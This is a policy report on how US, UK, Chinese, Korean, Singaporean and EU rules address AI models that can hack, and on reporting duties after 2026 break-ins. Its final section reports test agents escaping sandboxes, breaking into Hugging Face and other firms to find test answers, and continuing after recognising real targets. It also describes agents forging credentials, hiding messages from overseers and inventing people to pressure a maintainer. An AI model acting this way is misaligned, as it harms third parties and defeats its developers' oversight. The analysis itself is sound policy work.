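Section 2 of the order requires officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Company access programmes tend to miss these small defenders. The section also creates a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Without coordination, five companies with similar models could each report the same flaw to a volunteer maintainer. Section 4, on prosecutions, relies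 on existing laws against computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud, and adds no new offence.

### A finished framework that the public cannot read

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would begin using it.

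By September 3, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had sued federal agencies for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). A coalition of groups from the left and the right also asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview that big companies received. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the White House had still not published the framework.

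The government soon gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, but officials had redacted nearly everything of substance. Marcus learned little from them beyond the names of two White House technology officials who took part in the discussions (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement later that month. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

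The text of the June order therefore remains the best public guide to how the framework works. It specifies who should run the tests and what a developer may be invited to do, but not how well a model must hack to be covered, how a small developer can apply, or what would make a company a trusted partner.

The secrecy became harder to defend in November. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office. If the tests are secret and the testers answer to politicians, outsiders cannot tell a technical judgment from a favour to a friendly company, even though a president can reasonably want to know the results.

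### How much needs to be secret

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench. A realistic test might also contain unpatched flaws that criminals could exploit if they learned of them. A foreign intelligence service could infer even from the threshold which attacks worry the NSA most.

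These reasons justify hiding the test questions, and perhaps the exact threshold, but they are much weaker reasons to hide the procedure. Small developers need to know how a company applies, how long officials have to answer, and how they settle a dispute about trusted partners, and an attacker gains nothing from learning this.

AISI has published how many computers its test network contains, how often each model succeeded and what the test leaves out, without giving attackers instructions. Readers also know about the set-up error in Zero Energy. If the NSA's benchmark contains a similar error, only people with access to the classified material can find it, and a model might be placed on the wrong side of the threshold. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption and also "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency".

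NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint American and British assessment of a Chinese model, includes the model's score on an exploit-writing test and the margin of error. US officials could publish similar summaries for American models once their developers have released them. OpenAI already publishes much of the same information in its system cards, which weakens an objection developers might raise, that the summaries would advertise their models to criminals.

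### Whether a voluntary scheme is enough

The main argument for a voluntary scheme is that it can be set up quickly. Officials had a framework within 60 days of the order, and developers had little reason to fight it in court. The largest developers were already cooperating with government testers, and a developer that wants to sell to federal agencies has a commercial reason to continue.

The Trump administration could have required reports on cyber capabilities under the Defense Production Act, as President Biden's 2023 order did, but chose not to.

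The developers who most need checking can stay out of a voluntary scheme. A foreign company that publishes its model's weights has little reason to give the NSA an early look. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A full run on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the best open model in the study, and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

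If the same gap held for Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model sometime between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its results don't predict this, because Mythos Preview was such a large jump. Even a compulsory American scheme could not stop a foreign developer from posting weights online, but the early access in Section 3 would at least give defenders a head start.

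The scheme may also be less voluntary than it looks. The White House had already pressed Anthropic to limit access to Mythos Preview, and the June licence letter showed that the Commerce Department could force a company to switch a model off for everyone. A developer might now volunteer for testing mainly to avoid a similar letter. That could improve cooperation, but no public rule sets out what a developer must do to avoid government action. A published legal duty would be formally stricter but in some ways fairer.

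### Three proposals in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would let states, including California and New York, keep any stronger laws.

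Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is closest to the licensing that the June order disclaims. The Denver company could no longer tell the NSA about its model and then release it regardless of the result. The obvious objection is that approval would delay releases. AISI's work suggests that running the tests need not take long, but somebody has to keep building new ones. The Zero Energy test took five months to make, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it finished. A regulator with an outdated test could approve a dangerous model, or hold up a harmless one while waiting for a better test.

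Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. This would keep numbers that soon become obsolete out of the law, but developers might not know what the regulator will accept unless the regulator explains its decisions well.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This fits the evidence better than a single test before release. On-site evaluators could examine each new version of a model and might notice trouble during internal testing, when several of the summer's break-ins occurred. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

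Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If hacking ability kept to AISI's February trend and doubled every 4.7 months, models would by then complete tasks about fourteen times as long as they can today. That projection is unreliable, but it illustrates why supporters of the voluntary framework care so much about speed. The bills also need either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump rejected a voluntary 90-day review as a possible "blocker", so he seems unlikely to welcome a compulsory review.

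### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords (summarised in Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The NSA also wanted the companies to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had earlier told the government about weaknesses they had found.

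On December 5 the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The June order gives the NSA no power to stop research. Section 3 covers access to models, and the clearinghouse in Section 2 covers software flaws that a maker can patch. A weakness in a widely used encryption method is harder to repair, because thousands of products may depend on the method and their makers may need years to replace it. This is a good reason to keep the details confidential for a while, but also to start the repairs early, which is difficult if the people making them don't know what is wrong.

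The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American systems but spies on foreign ones, and a secret weakness in encryption would help it spy. The request may have had nothing to do with spying, but the agency's case would be stronger if an independent body had to review such requests and decide when to tell the makers of affected products about a weakness.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic would delay two companies that had reported their findings, while others could continue in private.

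## The United Kingdom, China and other countries, 2021 to 2026

The NSA could only ask OpenAI and Anthropic to stop looking for weaknesses in encryption, whereas China has more direct powers over software flaws. Since 2021 China has required makers of software and hardware to report flaws in their products to the state, and this matters more now that models can find flaws in large numbers. Britain's AISI tests how well models can hack, but no law requires developers to use it. South Korea requires developers of very large models to manage their risks, while Singapore gives companies voluntary advice on agents. None of these countries has set a legal limit on how well a model may hack.

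### British testing by agreement

AISI tests models with developers' consent and has no legal power to demand a model or delay a release. In May 2026, for example, it announced that it would work with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. AISI also helps companies fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), a government press release.

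Developers' cooperation has produced good evidence, including the December result in which two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest simulated network. But a developer can refuse a test, or stop cooperating after a bad result. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). This was only a request, whereas signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have promised to do roughly the same thing.

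Testing by agreement also gives outsiders little say over what developers publish. In an exchange printed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Byrne, a member of Parliament, told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Security concerns may have justified the redactions, but readers can't judge that without seeing the evidence.

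The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued a non-binding statement on December 1, 2026 for organisations that defend networks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as disconnecting whatever does not need the internet and patching the rest "within hours (rather than days)". The NCSC thinks the latest models could possibly, perhaps probably, break into some British company networks, especially those without basic protections. It does not regard AISI's test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

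The NCSC also expects open models to reach comparable skill during 2027. If AISI tested such a model only after release, the result would come too late to stop the model from spreading.

### The Computer Misuse Act and its reform

Britain's main hacking law, the *Computer Misuse Act* (1990), makes it a crime for anyone to knowingly access a computer without permission, even if they only want to warn the owner about a flaw.

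Section 3A of the Act, which covers tools, is in one respect broader than Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, which depends on a program's primary purpose. A person who supplies any program or data commits an offence under section 3A if they believe someone is likely to use it for hacking, whatever its main purpose. Every developer of a strong model expects some customers to misuse it, so on a literal reading even an ordinary release might be a crime. A prosecution seems very unlikely, because under their guidance prosecutors consider whether a tool is sold through legitimate channels and widely used for lawful work. Those factors would not protect someone who sells an unrestricted model on a criminal forum.

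Security researchers have campaigned for years for a legal defence for honest work. In February 2026 the opposition proposed that the government review whether one was needed, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), a record of the debate. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the government included the reform in a wider security bill in May. In its notes, the government promised to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals", according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*. But people briefed on the plans said the defence would not change most researchers' legal position, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*.

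Agents make this defence harder to draft. A researcher working by hand might examine a few systems belonging to strangers in a week, while an agent could try thousands in a night and crash some of them. A defence that depended only on good intentions would cover both kinds of testing. Parliament could instead protect researchers who limit what their agents may do, stop at the first proof of a flaw and tell the owner promptly. That would help honest researchers more than a very narrow defence, without allowing anyone to run an agent against the whole internet.

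### Britain's cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could give the government its first legal power to have models tested. The bill toughens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill was not yet law on November 30.

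The UK government tabled an amendment on AI on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece apparently about the same amendment, describes much broader powers, under which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require developers to test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refused.

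The power would reach developers through their customers. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. The power is therefore better suited to the risk that a model fails inside a power station than to the risk that someone uses it to attack one. Heron, the imaginary model from Lyon, could be covered if a water company used it to answer customers' letters, but not if its only British users were criminals attacking that company.

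Smith objects that the government introduced the clause too late for proper scrutiny, and that Britain depends on foreign models that developers might withhold. The first objection is strong, since the clause would affect companies that had no reason to follow a bill about utilities. Smith supports the second with research by GovAI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no dedicated AI law at the time, so the 7% must have had other causes. The EU figure better supports this objection, though it also reflects factors other than AI rules.

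### China's duty to report flaws

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect in September 2021. A company that learns of a flaw in its own software or hardware must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not it has a patch. The rules encourage but do not require outside researchers to report flaws. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a patch exists, and they may not share an undisclosed flaw with anyone abroad except the product's maker.

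In practice, researchers have faced more pressure than the text imposes. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the Log4Shell flaw and reported it to the American foundation that maintained the software. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

The main worry abroad is that the state could use the reports to exploit flaws before users can patch them. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that the ministry shares the reports with other bodies, some of them connected to China's main civilian intelligence agency.

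A model that finds flaws in bulk increases this advantage. The number of unpatched flaws the ministry knows about is roughly the number reported each month multiplied by the average number of months a repair takes. Suppose a company in Shenzhen finds ten flaws a month by hand and fixes each in a month. The ministry then knows of about ten that users can't yet patch. If a model finds 300 a month and the extra work raises the average repair time to three months, the ministry knows of about 900.

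Fixing vulnerabilities in large numbers is already realistic. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The Cabinet Office announced that two British government pilots with frontier AI helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems.

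The Chinese rules can also affect a finder in Europe. Suppose the security firm in Porto uses Heron to find a flaw in a router from Shenzhen that many European hospitals own. If the firm tells the maker, the ministry learns of the flaw within two days, perhaps weeks before the hospitals get a patch. If the firm stays silent, the hospitals remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds the flaw, and someone using another model probably will. Telling the maker still seems right, but the firm has good reason to warn the hospitals first so they can disconnect the router.

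There is a reasonable case for reporting flaws to a government early, because officials can warn power companies and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse in the US order of June 2026 has a similar aim. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report flaws to the authorities, but only those that attackers are already exploiting. That rule gives officials fewer secrets, because at least one attacker already knows about each flaw.

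### How far Chinese law reaches models

The 2021 rules, which were not written for AI models, require the maker of a flawed product to report the flaw. A Chinese developer whose model finds a flaw in someone else's software therefore does not have to tell the ministry. But if the developer runs the model as an online service and it reveals an undisclosed flaw to a user in Germany, the developer may have broken the ban on revealing such flaws to foreigners.

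Publishing the model's weights avoids this problem, because the German user can then find the flaw with a private copy, without the developer handing over any flaw. The rules therefore restrict the export of individual flaws much more than the export of the ability to find them, even though Chinese companies publish the best open models.

China's Cybersecurity Law already banned breaking into networks and supplying programs made specially for that purpose. The ban on such programs resembles the Budapest Convention's test and very probably doesn't cover general-purpose models. An amended version of the law took effect on January 1, 2026, with higher fines and its first article on AI. The article commits the state to support AI research and strengthen risk monitoring, but gives developers no specific duty to test whether a model can hack.

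The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, deals with hacking more directly but is not binding. The first edition listed finding vulnerabilities, cracking passwords and writing malicious code among the ways attackers could use AI. The second still lists cyberattacks as a misuse risk and puts more emphasis on loss of control. It does not set a level of hacking capability at which a developer must withhold a model.

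### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in California, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents. The Act does not single out hacking, but it lacks California's limit to attacks that a model carries out unsupervised, so a developer should also consider whether its model could help human attackers.

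The Act's penalties are light. The government can order a developer to correct a breach, and can fine a developer that ignores the order up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Officials promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act exempts AI used solely for defence or national security.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to limit an agent's access to tools and data, give it a traceable identity, and require human approval for serious or hard-to-reverse actions. These measures would help prevent an agent from entering someone else's network when its deployer did not intend it to, but they would not stop a criminal who chose not to apply them.

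Kyrychenko and colleagues see a conflict between rules that require human control and systems built to act autonomously. Singapore's advice eases this conflict by keeping human approval for the riskiest steps. That approach works only if someone can recognise those steps in advance, and it may look routine when an agent tries a password it happens to find.

Since 2022, Singapore has required by law that companies selling penetration tests there hold a licence. The firm in Porto would need one to sell tests using the imaginary agent Ferret to customers in Singapore. The licence depends mainly on whether the people running the firm are fit to do so, and officials do not measure how well Ferret hacks.

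| Country and instrument | Does it bind? | Whom it addresses | How it bears on hacking by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI testing | No | Developers that agree | Measures skill and tests safeguards |
| UK: NCSC statement | No | Organisations with networks | Advises on defence |
| UK: Computer Misuse Act | Yes | Everyone | Bans intrusion and supplying tools for it |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law | Essential services and their suppliers, perhaps including AI developers | Attack reports, and possibly compulsory model tests |
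| China: 2021 vulnerability rules | Yes | Product makers and people who find flaws | Gives the state early knowledge of flaws |
| China: amended Cybersecurity Law | Yes | Everyone, though its AI article addresses the state | Bans intrusion and special hacking programs |
| China: Framework 2.0 | No | Developers and users of AI | Lists cyberattacks as a misuse |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Yes | Developers of very large models | Requires general risk management |
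| Singapore: agentic AI framework | No | Mainly deployers | Limits what agents can reach |
| Singapore: testing licence | Yes | Firms that sell penetration tests | Checks the firm, not its agent |

### The Five Eyes warning

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an alliance of intelligence agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that models would soon be able to launch major cyberattacks that could overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance wrote. The warning created no legal duty. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in and to expose fewer systems to the internet.

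Martin reported in September that China's top intelligence official and the chair of the G20's Financial Stability Board had expressed worries similar to the alliance's. By then, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

That had begun to change by the end of November. According to Byrne's transcript, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Parliament that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC that month than in the previous six months combined. The figure is a poor measure of how fast attacks are growing, because he gave no totals and victims may have become quicker to suspect AI. Still, the June warning predicted this kind of increase.

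### The search for an international agreement

On November 30 Burnham chose to seek international principles before introducing a British AI bill, which has no timetable. A parliamentary human rights committee had called for comprehensive AI legislation in September, but the government stressed the role of existing regulators in its reply, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

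Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during the British presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check developers' work; and AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The last aim comes closest to a rule on AI help for human attackers. Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside AI companies, as the SAFE AI Act would require in the United States.

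The EU is also seeking a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels hopes President Trump will be easier to persuade after his party's losses in the midterm elections. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, argued that incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face often cross borders. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and several advocacy groups want the EU to support it. As of early December 2026, these efforts had produced no binding agreement on models that can hack.

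The United Nations cybercrime treaty opened for signature in October 2025 and needs forty ratifications to take effect. Like the Budapest Convention, it covers illegal access to computer systems and tools made for that purpose. It would help police pursue a criminal who uses an AI agent to attack from another country, but it would not require anyone to test the underlying model.

Burnham's choice partly makes sense, because the strongest models come from the United States and China and a British law alone could do little about how companies develop them. But Britain could require tests of models sold there without waiting for the G20, and it already has an institute with the expertise to run those tests. A pact also needs the consent of governments that use hacking for espionage, and none of the four aims clearly limits what those governments may do with a model.

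Britain hopes for agreement at a summit in November 2027, but the NCSC expects that open models will by then match the hacking skills that AISI measured in December 2026. Business Quarter reported that Burnham acknowledged governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit.

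## Break-ins by AI agents in 2026: reporting duties and liability

In 2026, agents from at least four developers broke into other organisations' computers, and the developers took between a day and nearly two months to tell the public. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would have developers report incidents quickly. EU rules very probably required a report in the most serious case, but California's did not, and no US federal law clearly required one in any of the cases. Who should pay for the damage is even less clear, because hacking laws punish people who intend to enter a system without permission, and no person intended that in these cases.

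### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. The models got onto the internet, which the test did not allow, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, also took part.

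Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20 and told Hugging Face and the public the next day. OpenAI (2026) updated its first statement to add that the models had also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services.

The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open.

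- Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. It then used that company's login details to go further.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

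Anthropic had found all three cases by July 24, began notifying the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* also covered a fourth case. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

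AISI, by contrast, had given its agents internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

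Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, CNN reported. On September 18, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, partly by guessing login details that it treated as within the test's scope (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for a comment. It also describes an OpenAI agent that breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government, and did so by writing to a general public inbox. Such delays matter because a victim that has not noticed an intrusion has no reason to change its passwords.

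### What the AI Act counts as a serious incident

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
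- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considered this definition abstract until the European Commission drafted guidance on it. That guidance covers high-risk systems, so it helps only indirectly with general-purpose models.

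The Hugging Face break-in does not clearly match any harm on the list. It did not injure anyone or shut down a power station. A lawyer could argue that the cost of cleaning up dozens of servers was serious harm to property, or that taking private data breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover the break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI had to report it, but that future incidents may not have to be reported.

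The EU's Code of Practice makes the case for reporting much stronger because it sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, also treat such breaches as serious incidents.

| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
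| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Much the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |

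The Act sets separate deadlines for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Freshfields, their developers must normally report to national authorities within 15 days, or within two days in some urgent cases.

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its models on July 20, so its five-day deadline was July 25. Anthropic identified its first three cases on July 24, so its deadline would have been July 29, the day before it told the public.

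According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the first report must contain what the developer knows by then and record what is still missing. In Australia, OpenAI finished its internal investigation before telling the government, and it later apologised for not sharing preliminary findings sooner. The Code would not allow that delay. While the incident is unresolved, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

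OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code; Meta refused. Meta must still follow the Act, but it can argue for the narrower definition and has no fixed number of days in which to report. It therefore has more room than the signatories not to report a break-in.

In an earlier case, in May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv added that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. Whether OpenAI broke the Act therefore depends on what its models did to RubyGems and what harm followed.

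### Models that escape before their release

The AI Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers quoted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) say that, because of this exclusion, the Act does not cover the summer's tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centred on when a company puts something on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model that is still in testing.

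The Commission says a developer's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", which is a reasonable reading for a model the developer plans to sell.

Neither side's argument works for every model involved. The exclusion covers work "prior to" release, so it is a poor defence for a test of a model that customers can already use. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market when it helped attack Hugging Face, and Mythos 5 was available to some customers. The same reasoning applies to Opus 4.7 if it was already on sale when it was tested.

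It is harder to tell whether the Act covers the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The Act defines a provider partly as someone who puts a model on the market. OpenAI never did that with this model, never intended to sell it, and deactivated it afterwards. The Act could still apply if the attack on a real company turned the test into one in real-world conditions, though OpenAI never chose those conditions.

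Suppose the company in Lyon trains a successor to its imaginary model Heron purely for research, and the successor breaks into ten firms during a test. If the exclusion applies, the company may not have to tell the AI Office. It very probably would have to if the released Heron had been running alongside the successor and had copied one file, even though the damage to the ten firms would have been almost the same. The Commission can ask companies to report incidents like the first one voluntarily, but only the EU's lawmakers can remove the exclusion.

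| Case | Did the developer have to tell the AI Office? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Very probably, since a released model took part. OpenAI did notify the Office |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Probably, for any model already on the market |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Doubtful, because of the exclusion for research and testing |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 and Sol | Doubtful, because the worst attempts failed |
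| Google, three companies | Probably, if the Gemini model was already on the market |
| Meta, one company | Unclear, because Meta has not signed the Code |

It is also unclear whether developers must report break-ins outside Europe. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not expressly require the harm to happen in Europe, but the reporting duty exists to control risks at EU level. A developer might reasonably think that it need not report a break-in at an Australian health portal to the AI Office. The Office still has good reason to want the report, because the same agent could have attacked a Belgian portal the next day.

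### Why American state law required no report

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California joined them in January 2026, but SB 53 covers only a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
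- a catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, results in harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last kind needs no victim, so it comes closest to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's agents hid messages to each other where the company did not expect them, and they forged administrator credentials. But it is debatable whether hiding a message is deception "against" the developer. The act also excludes deception during a test designed to produce it. That exception probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its test to produce hacking rather than deception. Even so, OpenAI would have had to accept that the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

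California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-in so far has clearly met it. New York and Illinois will give developers less time to report than California does, but the shorter deadlines will apply only to incidents that must be reported.

GovAI recommends that lawmakers extend the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI's history supports this. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious agent activity, but on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A duty to report near misses might have brought in an outsider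 about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Requiring a report of every attempt might also overwhelm officials, because agents very often try forbidden things in tests of hacking ability. A workable rule could require a report only when an agent gets past a barrier that its developer had relied on, such as a block on internet access. That rule would have covered the events of late May but not every failed attempt.

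Other developers may learn little from an incident even when it is reported. GovAI points out that the EU requires neither an independent investigation nor regular sharing of the lessons. OpenAI voluntarily let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face case. GovAI proposes making such investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and having officials check that the developer makes the fixes it promises.

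Victims often have firmer reporting duties than developers. Under the GDPR, an organisation that loses control of personal data must normally tell its data protection authority within 72 hours, whoever caused the breach. A company in Lisbon whose customer records Heron had copied would have to meet that deadline, while the developer might have no duty to report.

### The AI Office's first steps

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

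On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than thirty developers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's approach had been very cooperative until then. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The requests covered security, external testing and monitoring after release. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn of break-ins that developers have not reported.

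*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that by mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. According to Constantin, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

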